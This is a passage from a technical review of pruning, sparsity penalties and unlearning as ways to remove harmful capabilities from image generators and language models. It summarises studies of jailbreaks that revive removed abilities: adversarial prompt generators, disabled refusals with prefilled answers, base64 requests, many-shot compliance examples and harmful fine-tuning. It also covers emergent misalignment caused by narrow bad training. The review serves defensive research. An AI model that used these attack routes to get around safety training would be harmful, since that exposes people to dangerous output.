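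A plausible explanation for the failure is that a generator trained only on other class names gets no training signal about the word "aeroplane". A classifier scores every class on every image, so training on each retained image pushes down the forgotten class's score. In the generator, only the penalty acts on weights specific to that word, and much of the ability to draw aeroplanes lies in weights the model also needs to draw birds and cars.

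SalUn succeeded by training the model to respond to the forgotten name as if it were another name. In a larger test with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, it removed one of ten object classes at a time. A separate classifier found that, on average, 99.8% of the images generated for the forgotten name no longer showed the object. This is evidence that the prompt was redirected, but the weights that draw the object could still be in the model.

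Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, apply an L1 penalty to a part of the generator where the problem is convex. In the cross-attention layers, the model multiplies a list of numbers c that represents the prompt by weight matrices W, and passes the results to the layers that produce the image. For each matrix, their method SPACE minimises

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W⁰cᵢ*‖² + λ₁ Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W⁰cⱼ‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W⁰‖² + λ Σ |W_ab|

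The first sum, over the concepts to erase, makes each prompt cᵢ produce what a harmless substitute cᵢ* produced with the original weights W⁰. The second sum keeps the results for other prompts cⱼ the same. The third term keeps the weights near their original values, and the last is an L1 penalty on the weights themselves. Without this last term, the objective is the same as in UCE, an earlier method, and has an exact one-step solution.

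The loss is quadratic, and the third term makes it strongly convex, so the objective has a single minimum. SPACE approaches it with proximal updates and momentum. A thousand updates take less than two minutes and set 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights in larger models to exactly zero.

SPACE removes most of the original weights, so its edit is very large, whereas SalUn's is sparse. For a weight that the first two sums do not affect, the minimum is its original value soft-thresholded by λ/(2λ₂). With λ₂ = 1 and λ = 0.03, which are among the settings Novello and Tonello use, the threshold is 0.015. SPACE thus removes small weights throughout the layer, whether or not they relate to the concept to be erased.

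The effect on other concepts varies. The table shows how often CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised the requested artistic style after the researchers erased Van Gogh's from Stable Diffusion XL.

| Requested style | Original | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Watercolour | 100% | 98% | 92% |
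| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 74% |

SPACE weakened Van Gogh's style more than UCE did, but it damaged Picasso's even more and Warhol's almost as much. When the researchers erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of Picasso's style was 92%, so the damage is hard to predict. Novello and Tonello show that, for a given number of updates, the erasure works only when λ is above zero, and that increasing UCE's erasure strength does not have the same effect. Because so much else changed, it would also be useful to test pruning these layers to the same sparsity without the erasure term.

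Results for nudity are stronger. The next table gives the share of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in which a detector found nudity. I2P is a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use algorithms to write prompts that get past defences against such images. RECE repeatedly searches for prompts that revive the removed concept and erases those as well.

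| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| UCE | 39.4% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| RECE | 17.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| SPACE | 21.1% | 27.7% | 14.1% |
| SPACE, stronger penalty | 2.8% | 24.5% | 6.3% |

The penalty makes the erasure much harder to get around than UCE alone, but a quarter of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still get around it. Novello and Tonello also varied the penalty on another model, Juggernaut-XL. The number of images containing nudity fell from 78 in the original model to 48 with λ = 0.025 and 19 with λ = 0.04, but the higher penalty also moved images for harmless prompts further from those of the original model. SPACE edits the cross-attention layers, which only connect prompts to images, and does not alter the layers that generate the image. Even a very sparse matrix may therefore only block the usual route to an ability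 that the rest of the network still has.

### Zeros that depend on deleted data

If pruning comes before unlearning, the forget set may have influenced which weights are zero. Xiao and colleagues argue that the pattern of zeros is therefore a trace of the deleted data. They pruned ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity twice, once with all the training images and once without 5% of them, and report that only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same in both cases.

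That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it is the share of weights pruned in one network that are also pruned in the other, two unrelated patterns at 60% sparsity would agree on 60% by chance. The two networks' patterns would then have almost nothing in common beyond chance, a bigger difference than the loss of 5% of the data should explain. Iterative pruning is also sensitive to the random order of the training images, so a comparison with two runs on identical data is needed to show how much of the difference comes from the deletion. Jia and colleagues' finding that iterative pruning interferes with forgetting is better evidence that the forget set influences the pattern.

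Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy they call un-pruning, which repeats three steps:

1. Give every pruned weight a non-zero value again, either at random or from the start of the original training.
2. Apply an existing unlearning method to the full network.
3. Restore a small share of the pruned weights, choosing the largest.

The method first reopens connections that pruning had closed, because most unlearning methods leave zero weights at zero. At the end, it prunes the smallest weights to return the network to its original sparsity. Reopening connections is a drawback for removing a capability, and makes sense only when the aim is to match a network that had never seen the data.

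The method is fast. At 60% sparsity, retraining and pruning again took 12,217 seconds, and un-pruning took between 48 and 1,778, depending on the unlearning method. How close it comes to the target is less clear. Xiao and colleagues measured the difference between the weights of the un-pruned network and those of the retrained and re-pruned one, using a statistic (the KL divergence) that is zero for identical distributions. These are some of the results:

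| Network | 40% sparse | 60% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before un-pruning | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruned with Fisher forgetting | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |
| Un-pruned with certified unlearning | 16.49 | 19.32 | 19.08 |
| Un-pruned with gradient ascent | 19.05 | 19.66 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruned with WoodFisher | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |

With Fisher forgetting, the difference fell by 14% to 31%. With four of the six unlearning methods tested, it fell by at most slightly more than 1%. Another test measured how well an attacker could reconstruct training images from the sparse network. After un-pruning for a 20% deletion, a measure of similarity between the reconstructed and real images fell from 0.44 to 0.38, an improvement that still left most of the original similarity.

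### Letting the forget set guide the pruning

*PruneForget* uses the forget set to choose what to prune. It divides the network into groups of weights, such as channels, and gives each group a sensitivity score based on the gradients of two losses with respect to its weights. The first loss pushes the network's predictions on the forget set towards uniform, and the second is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The score is the size of the first gradient divided by the size of the second. A high score means the group matters more to the forget set than to the retain set.

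The method has three stages and uses the score in the first two. During sparse training, it raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set, and adds a penalty on each group in proportion to its score. During pruning, it divides the usual measure of each group's importance by the group's score and removes the groups with the lowest results. Finally, it fine-tunes the smaller network with the same two losses but no penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of squared weights, so it shrinks groups without making them exactly zero. The zeros come from pruning, which removes whole channels.

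The paper's baselines are informative about pruning in general. The table gives error rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the task is to forget a random 10% of the training images. SFRon is a recent gradient-based unlearning method.

| Procedure | Forgotten images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the forget set, then prune | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Prune the original network | 5.2% | 5.9% |
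| Prune the original network, then unlearn with SFRon | 20.9% | 9.6% |

Unlearning after pruning raised the error on forgotten images far too much. The network became more than twice as likely to misclassify a forgotten image than a new one, which could reveal which images someone had asked to delete. Pruning the original network, with no separate unlearning method, came far closer to the reference and took less than half the time. A network that had kept training on the forgotten images would classify nearly all of them correctly, so an error of 5.2% suggests that the pruning procedure trained only on the retained ones. If so, most of the forgetting came from sparse training, pruning and fine-tuning on the retain set. PruneForget also reports results close to those of retraining and then pruning, in less time, but it could improve only slightly on the simpler procedure in this test.

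## Pruning harmful capabilities from language models

Some researchers have tried to remove unwanted capabilities from language models by pruning, without a sparsity penalty. They choose which weights or neurons to prune by comparing how much the unwanted capability depends on them with how much the wanted tasks do. These experiments test the first assumption behind a sparsity penalty, that an unwanted capability has its own weights.

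A model might know how a piece of malware works, be able to write it, and tend to write it on request. Removing only the tendency makes the model refuse. If the ability is also removed, the model can't write the malware even when an attacker gets past the refusal. But if the knowledge remains, a little further training may restore the ability.

### Neurons that respond to code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code, a broad skill that is fairly safe to experiment with. They ran several models on code and on ordinary text and measured the average size of each neuron's output. A neuron's score was

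average size on code / (average size on ordinary text + a small constant)

so the highest scores went to neurons that were active mainly on code. They removed the top 2% of neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then recalculated the scores and repeated. Recalculating matters because other neurons can take over the work of those already removed.

In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion weights, pruning neurons until accuracy on code fell by about 35% also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 5%. Accuracy here means how often the model's top guess for the next word or word fragment is right. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 20%. The neurons are therefore specialised, but not enough for pruning to remove coding skill without noticeably reducing accuracy on ordinary text. Python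 was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, as we would expect if similar skills share more neurons.

The result also depends on which neurons the researchers prune. In a smaller OPT model, pruning feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the drop in performance on code and the drop on ordinary text. Pruning attention neurons produced a gap of up to 28.4 points. In Pythia, a model from the research group EleutherAI, both gaps peaked at about 46 points.

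These results seem to conflict with those of Michaud and colleagues, who found that random pruning worked about as well as pruning by importance when they specialised a small Llama model in Python. But they retrained the model after pruning, which can hide differences between pruning methods, and their importance score measured only what the model needed for Python. Pochinkov and Schoots compared each neuron's activity on two kinds of text, which is a better way to find neurons used for one skill but not the other. Their method reduces the model's ability to produce code, but accuracy on code does not measure how much programming knowledge remains in the other neurons.

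### Scoring weights for harmful responses

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied a similar idea to single weights and to harmful requests. They gave each weight two scores:

- The harm score estimates how much less likely a set of harmful responses would become if the weight were zero.
- The usefulness score estimates how much the same change would affect responses to ordinary instructions.

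Both estimates come from gradients, so the researchers did not have to remove the weights one at a time. They pruned the weights with the highest harm scores, except those that were also among the most important for ordinary instructions. They calculated the scores from 412 harmful requests and 412 ordinary instructions, each paired with a response.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which companies had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Orgad and colleagues pruned between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model. By comparison, a single step of Pochinkov and Schoots's method removes about 1.3% of the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model.

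Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random weights of similar size, in the same numbers and the same parts of the network, changed neither harmful output nor ordinary performance. Pruning the weights with the next-highest harm scores reduced harmful output, but less than pruning the highest-scoring weights did.

Harmful responses use more of the network than the few weights the method prunes. The harm score initially selects the weights that harmful responses depend on most strongly, about 0.004% of Llama's weights, which is at least four times the share that Orgad and colleagues report pruning. If both percentages refer to roughly the same total, the method left most of the selected weights in place because they were also important for ordinary instructions. The researchers also found that the model does not work at all when every weight except the pruned ones is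 set to zero. They conclude that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient.

The pruned weights are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues searched for a continuous run of layers where pruning the chosen weights would have the same effect as pruning them throughout the network. In Llama, the shortest run they found covered half the layers. In the Qwen models, no run of half the layers or fewer was enough.

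The usefulness score protects less than 0.1% of the weights, and the harm score picks out from the rest the few that matter for harmful responses. A penalty that uses only retained data has no forget set, and therefore no equivalent of the harm score. It would have to shrink far more weakly supported weights to reach those few.

### How much harmful output remains

Orgad and colleagues measured harmful output with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1. A high score requires specific and relevant help with the harmful request, so a vague answer scores low even if the model does not refuse. In the hardest test, the researchers disabled the model's tendency to refuse and started its answer for it, as if it had already agreed to help.

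The table gives average scores in this test. The validation requests come from the same collection as those used to score the weights, and the test requests come from another. The validation figures are for the best pruning settings that lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by at most 5 percentage points. These settings may differ slightly from those used for the test figures.

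| Model | Validation, unpruned | Validation, pruned | Test, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Pruning nearly eliminates harmful output on the validation requests but is much less effective on the new requests in the test set. The unpruned Llama scored 0.67 on the test requests, and pruning reduced that score by about half. Qwen2.5-32B kept even more of its harmful capability. The weaker effect on new requests suggests that the pruned weights are partly specific to the requests the researchers used to find them.

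The pruned models did better against most other attacks. Each cell below gives the score before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Request written in base64 | not tested | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
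| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The researchers did not test Llama with base64 because the model could not read that encoding. The base64 result is encouraging because the responses used for scoring answered plain-text requests. Reducing the model's output of harmful text can therefore protect against an input format that nobody had listed, although the developer still has to list examples of harm. Llama's weak results with invented examples show the risk of relying on one attack strength. With up to four examples, its score after pruning was at most 0.004, but with 16 it was 0.245, slightly higher than the unpruned model's 0.218.

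### The cost on ordinary tasks

Pruning reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests fell by five and four points, respectively. The largest drop among the benchmarks was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

Pruning also caused a more serious loss that standard benchmarks did not detect. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one now began with an apology 73.0% of the time and the larger one 45.9%.

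This is a small example of the problem with whitelisting. The ordinary instructions used for the usefulness score did not protect a wanted ability that was close to an unwanted one. Including more questions about finance might have protected it, but only if the developer had thought of them beforehand. Safety behaviour can also depend on only a few weights, so careless pruning may damage it.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

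Orgad and colleagues next asked whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They calculated harm scores from one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both categories. For example, when they tested transfer from malware to privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

Pruning for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful output in almost every other. The weights pruned for different categories also overlapped considerably, but hardly overlapped with the weights most important for answering factual questions. So producing malware and producing hate speech depend on some of the same weights, even though they require very different knowledge. The most natural explanation is that these weights help the model comply with harmful requests in general.

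This transfer means that pruning with a few known examples may also remove harms that nobody has listed. But all the categories contain the sort of request that developers train models to refuse, so the transfer gives little reason to expect that pruning for malware would remove a hidden backdoor, or a dangerous skill that the model had never learned to treat as harmful.

The same method could not isolate factual knowledge. When the researchers pruned the weights most important for TriviaQA, harmful output fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. The weights used for factual answers seem to support many other tasks, possibly because features share neurons. The success with harmful responses therefore may not carry over to dangerous knowledge, which might be stored like any other knowledge.

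### The effect of alignment training

Alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and give answers people prefer, seems to make these weights separable. With a loss of at most 5 percentage points on TriviaQA, pruning reduced harmful output by 92.2% in the instruction-trained Llama but by only 47.5% in the version before that training.

OLMo-3-7B is an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, so the change can be followed from one stage to the next. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output that pruning achieved while lowering the TriviaQA score by at most 10 points. For the first column of results, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer. For the second, they also disabled its refusals.

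| Training stage | Answer started | Refusals disabled too |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47.1% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning mostly worked by making the model refuse more often, so the benefit largely disappeared once refusals were disabled. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pruning also damaged the model's ability to produce harmful responses. The 10-point allowance is generous, since these models answered fewer than half the factual questions correctly to begin with. With a 5-point allowance, the last two reductions in the right-hand column are 83.1% and 72.8%.

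Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates harmful responses into fewer weights, but they acknowledge that a controlled experiment would be needed to separate its effect from that of additional training in general. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, support their view. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points in ordinary performance allowed, pruning reduced its harmful output by only 39.7%. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not separate harmful output from ordinary performance in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and in the one with 7 billion they could do so only with a substantial loss of performance.

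If this explanation is right, the weights that pruning removes are largely a product of safety training. Developers trained the model to treat a class of requests differently, and it may have learned to handle those requests with separate weights. An unlisted capability has had no such training, so there is less reason to expect its weights to be separable.

### Ability without loss of knowledge

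Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned models still understood harm by asking them to judge whether requests were harmful and explain why. At first the models refused almost every request for an explanation. When the researchers wrote the start of each answer for them, the average quality of the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.2 for Llama, down from 4.6 before pruning, and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B, down from 5.0.

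Both models could also still judge whether requests were harmful, but less accurately. They recognised at least 90% of harmful requests, but Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2% before pruning. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model could in principle understand harm without being able to cause it, which would be useful for moderating content. The pruned models fall short of this because they refuse to discuss harm unless someone forces the start of the answer.

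In a retraining test from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful requests with responses, which largely restored the pruned models' scores. Another language model then rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the models' answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The median rating was 9 for the unpruned models. The pruned models received more low ratings because some of their answers had the form of harmful instructions but lacked the necessary details. Thirty examples are unlikely to teach a model the facts about malware, fraud and violence, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

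The method therefore removes much of the tendency to produce harmful responses and some of the ability, but leaves most of the knowledge in place. The evidence for the loss of ability is that, even with refusals disabled, harmful output fell and the pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text.

### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

The same scoring method can also prevent a tendency from forming. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

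Orgad and colleagues used three datasets: bad medical advice, dangerous suggestions about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each dataset, the procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples.
2. Use this copy to answer another 1,000 prompts from the same dataset.
3. Find the weights that these answers depend on, and prune them from the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

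The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones but showed less misalignment on other subjects. Pruning weights found with one dataset usually also helped when the fine-tuning used another. Pruning random weights made no difference, and pruning for harmful responses helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem to depend mainly on different weights. Pruning did more damage to other abilities in some cases. For example, pruning Qwen2.5-14B using the extreme sports dataset significantly reduced its performance on coding tasks.

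Here pruning reduced unwanted generalisation but did not remove the narrow behaviour, which the training data still rewarded. This agrees with the results for spurious features in image classifiers, where pruning helped little while the data still supported the feature.

### Removing connections to unsafe outputs

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could learn its task on their own. It proposes that models with safety training still contain subnetworks responsible for unsafe behaviour, and uses a greedy search, which takes 455 seconds, to find and prune them. The paper reports fewer unsafe outputs and lower success rates for several attacks, with overall performance maintained. The method also works on models that take both images and text.

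Like the models in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the pruned models can still recognise unsafe requests. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* attributes their safe responses to the loss of connections that lead from such requests to unsafe outputs. Pruning therefore mainly changes the model's tendency to produce unsafe output. A model can respond safely to an unsafe request and still have the knowledge and ability to respond unsafely.

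### A sparse edit of low rank

Both of these methods assume that researchers can find particular weights responsible for a behaviour. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, object that a single component often serves several capabilities, while one capability can spread over many components. Instead of removing weights, they add a small correction to many weight matrices at once. Each edited matrix is

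W = W⁰ + 8BA

where W⁰ holds the original weights, which stay fixed. B has only two columns and A has only two rows. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. The edit can change every weight in the matrix, but only in a simple pattern, which is what "low rank" means.

For each question, the training loss includes

log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of a wrong answer)

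so lowering it makes the model less able to tell the two apart. Three other terms limit the side effects. One penalises any effect of the edit on general text, another is an L2 penalty on the entries of A and B, and the third is an L1 penalty on the same entries. If the L1 penalty brings both numbers in a row of B to zero, the corresponding row of W keeps its original values. Fu and colleagues minimise the total with AdamW, a version of Adam, which would leave few entries at exactly zero without a thresholding step.

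Like the penalty on changed weights in SalUn, this L1 penalty limits the edit and does not help remove capabilities that nobody has listed.

Fu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, targeting skills such as translation, common sense and moral reasoning. They report that it removed these skills while preserving general ones. They measured removal by how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. This can overstate removal, because a model that nearly always gives the wrong answer a higher probability can still distinguish the two. The loss as written even pushes the model toward this, since it keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. The other terms penalize large changes, but do not specifically prevent this reversal.

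SCALPEL suppresses the ability to choose or produce the right answer. It adds its edit, 8BA, to the original weights, so subtracting 8BA restores the capability exactly. Its targets are ordinary skills, such as translation, and success with these is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

### Unlearning in sparse language models

Jia and colleagues found in image experiments that every unlearning method they tried removed more of a forgotten class when they pruned the network first. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for language models.

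Their clearest results come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They applied four unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, first with all its weights and then with the smallest half set to zero. They used MMLU, a broad exam, to measure how much knowledge of other subjects remained. The original model scored 64% on the biology questions and 58% on MMLU. Guessing would give about 25% on either.

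| Unlearning method | Biology, dense | Biology, sparse | MMLU, dense | MMLU, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 35% | 43% | 35% |
| NPO | 27% | 35% | 44% | 38% |
| UNDIAL | 35% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| SatImp | 26% | 33% | 54% | 47% |

The sparse models forgot less of the hazardous material and lost more of everything else. Wang and colleagues explain this by the number of weights that unlearning can change. In their experiments, pruned weights stay at zero, so only the surviving weights can move. Let Fᵢ be the average squared gradient for weight i on the forget set. For small changes Δᵢ in the weights, the change in the model's output on that set is roughly

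½ Σ Fᵢ Δᵢ²

Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. If every Fᵢ were the same and half the weights were frozen, the rest would have to move about 1.4 times as far to have the same effect. Larger changes to them are more likely to damage other knowledge, which fits the lower MMLU scores. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so steps that were too small for the sparse models could also explain some of the weaker forgetting.

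Their remedy, SAU, updates only the 30% of surviving weights with the largest squared gradients on the forget set, and increases the gradients for those weights to compensate for the frozen ones. With GradDiff, this reduced the sparse model's biology score from 35% to 29% and raised its MMLU score from 35% to 42%. SAU also recovered part of the loss with the other methods. These methods are all meant to remove knowledge, but a low multiple-choice score shows only that the model no longer selects the right answers.

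A second test, TOFU, measures how well a model forgets biographies of invented authors, and its results are harder to interpret. With one method, NPO, the forgetting score rose from 0.74 to 0.79 after pruning the smallest half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. A higher score should mean more forgetting, because the original model scored 0.06 and a model retrained without the biographies scored 0.72, but Wang and colleagues describe the rise as a sign that the model kept the knowledge. The overall result became worse because the model's general usefulness fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

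In one example, Wang and colleagues also pruned a model after unlearning. The model had stopped naming one of the invented authors, but could name him again after pruning. Frozen weights cannot explain this, because all the weights could change during unlearning. One possible explanation is that unlearning made small changes to many weights, and pruning removed enough of those changes for the original answer to return.

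Frozen weights can't fully explain the difference from the image results either. Most unlearning methods leave pruned weights at zero, and the image networks had a much larger share of pruned weights. Several other differences may matter more:

- **The cost of pruning.** ResNet-18 could lose 95% of its weights and still classify the retained images well. Removing half of a language model's weights without retraining may already harm it. Wang and colleagues do not compare their results with a model that they pruned but did not unlearn, so the table does not separate the damage from pruning and the damage from unlearning.
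- **The target.** An image classifier can forget a class by never giving one label. A language model has no single output for knowledge of biology, and related facts appear throughout its other knowledge.
- **The number of spare weights.** The image classifier had about 11 million weights to distinguish ten kinds of object. A language model uses its weights for a far wider range of tasks, so fewer of those that survive pruning may be free to change without affecting something else.

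## Language models trained to be sparse from the start

Ordinary training produces language models in which many features share neurons, and pruning a finished model has to work with that arrangement. Another option is to hold most of the weights at zero during training, so that separate skills are less likely to share weights. A sparse model still learns any unwanted capability that its training data reward, but it might store that capability in separate weights, which would allow more precise removal later.

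Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, making them sparse from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Each training step has three parts:

1. Update every weight with AdamW, including the weights that are at zero.
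2. Rank the entries of each weight matrix by absolute value.
3. Keep a fixed number of the largest and set the rest to exactly zero.

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The model starts dense, and the number of weights allowed to be non-zero falls steadily over the first half of training, then stays at its target. The limit also covers biases and the embedding layer, which Huang and Lee exempted from their penalty. One small table stays dense; it adjusts the prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment) using only the current token.

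Suppose a matrix contains the weights 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 after an update. Keeping the two largest in magnitude gives 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. Soft-thresholding by 0.3 produces the same zeros but shrinks the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.2. With an L1 penalty, the number of zeros depends on the penalty's strength. Gao and colleagues instead choose the number of zeros, which determines the cut-off, and only ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights above it.

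The two methods also treat unused weights differently. An L1 penalty shrinks them to zero, but under a limit on the number of non-zero weights, an unused weight remains until weight decay makes it one of the smallest in its matrix. Gao and colleagues used a weight decay constant of 0.1, so with a step size of 0.001, an unused weight at twice the cut-off would take about 6,900 steps to fall below it. Another weight would then take its place, since the number of non-zero weights is fixed. Simply continuing this training on a retain set would therefore be a slow and uncertain way to remove a capability.

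Gao and colleagues also tested a smooth approximation to the L0 penalty on a small language task. The model's loss was slightly higher than with the fixed limit at every level of sparsity. A heavy penalty often switched off all the weights and stopped learning, much as a penalty can hold a product of two small weights at zero. They did not test an L1 penalty in this comparison.

### Isolating a circuit

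A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes between layers. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes.

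To find the circuit for a task, the researchers froze the model and trained an on/off gate for each node, much as other researchers did for single weights in image classifiers. The sparsity penalty was a constant times the number of nodes left on. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

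The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. For the same task loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

Increasing sparsity at a fixed model size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When the model was made wider with the same number of non-zero weights, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved.

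### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One of the sparse models predicts the correct closing mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

At the opening quotation mark, an early layer computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

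A later attention head copies this information to the end of the text. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. It then copies an average of the values stored at those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant and the key is the general detector, so the head attends to the opening mark. The value is the number that distinguishes the two kinds of mark. If the copied number is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

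The argument from missing support depends on a skill having a handful of weights that a developer could list and delete, and this circuit comes close. But it is not fully separate from the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 edges, only 9 of which belong to the circuit, so deleting the components would also cut the other 32. Gao and colleagues found that setting the query to zero raised the model's average loss on its training data by only about 0.00015, but they did not report how much of the rise came from quotation marks and how much from other text.

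Circuits for harder tasks are more entangled with the rest of the network. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the result is large enough. The six channels that do most of this computation have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Another 59 components, which Gao and colleagues left out of their description, have 1,217 more edges. They still used the description to predict correctly that the model would fail on long nested lists, because averaging over a longer text weakens the signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

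### Whether the model uses the circuit

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the search could also find circuits for things the model did not do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

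Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was turned off. One node distinguished questions from statements in the isolated circuit but not in the full model. In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences about one man and one woman, where the task was to identify which of them a pronoun referred to. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so the shortcut these circuits relied on could not explain its success.

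Drori attributes these failures to the search rather than to sparse training. He replaced the inactive nodes' outputs with zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but, as he acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. A developer who tries to remove a capability by deleting an unfaithful circuit may leave the model's real mechanism in place. Gao and colleagues' reverse test gives some protection because it shows that their circuits contain nodes the task depends on, but it does not show that the circuits contain all such nodes.

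### Roles for individual weights

Searching for a circuit requires a task to search with, so it cannot reveal a capability that nobody has listed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead. They wanted a short rule for each weight that says on which inputs it matters. Their procedure has four steps:

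1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a large body of text.
2. Show the most affected passages to a language model, which writes about 100 candidate rules as short computer programs.
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it does not.
4. Test the best rule on new text.

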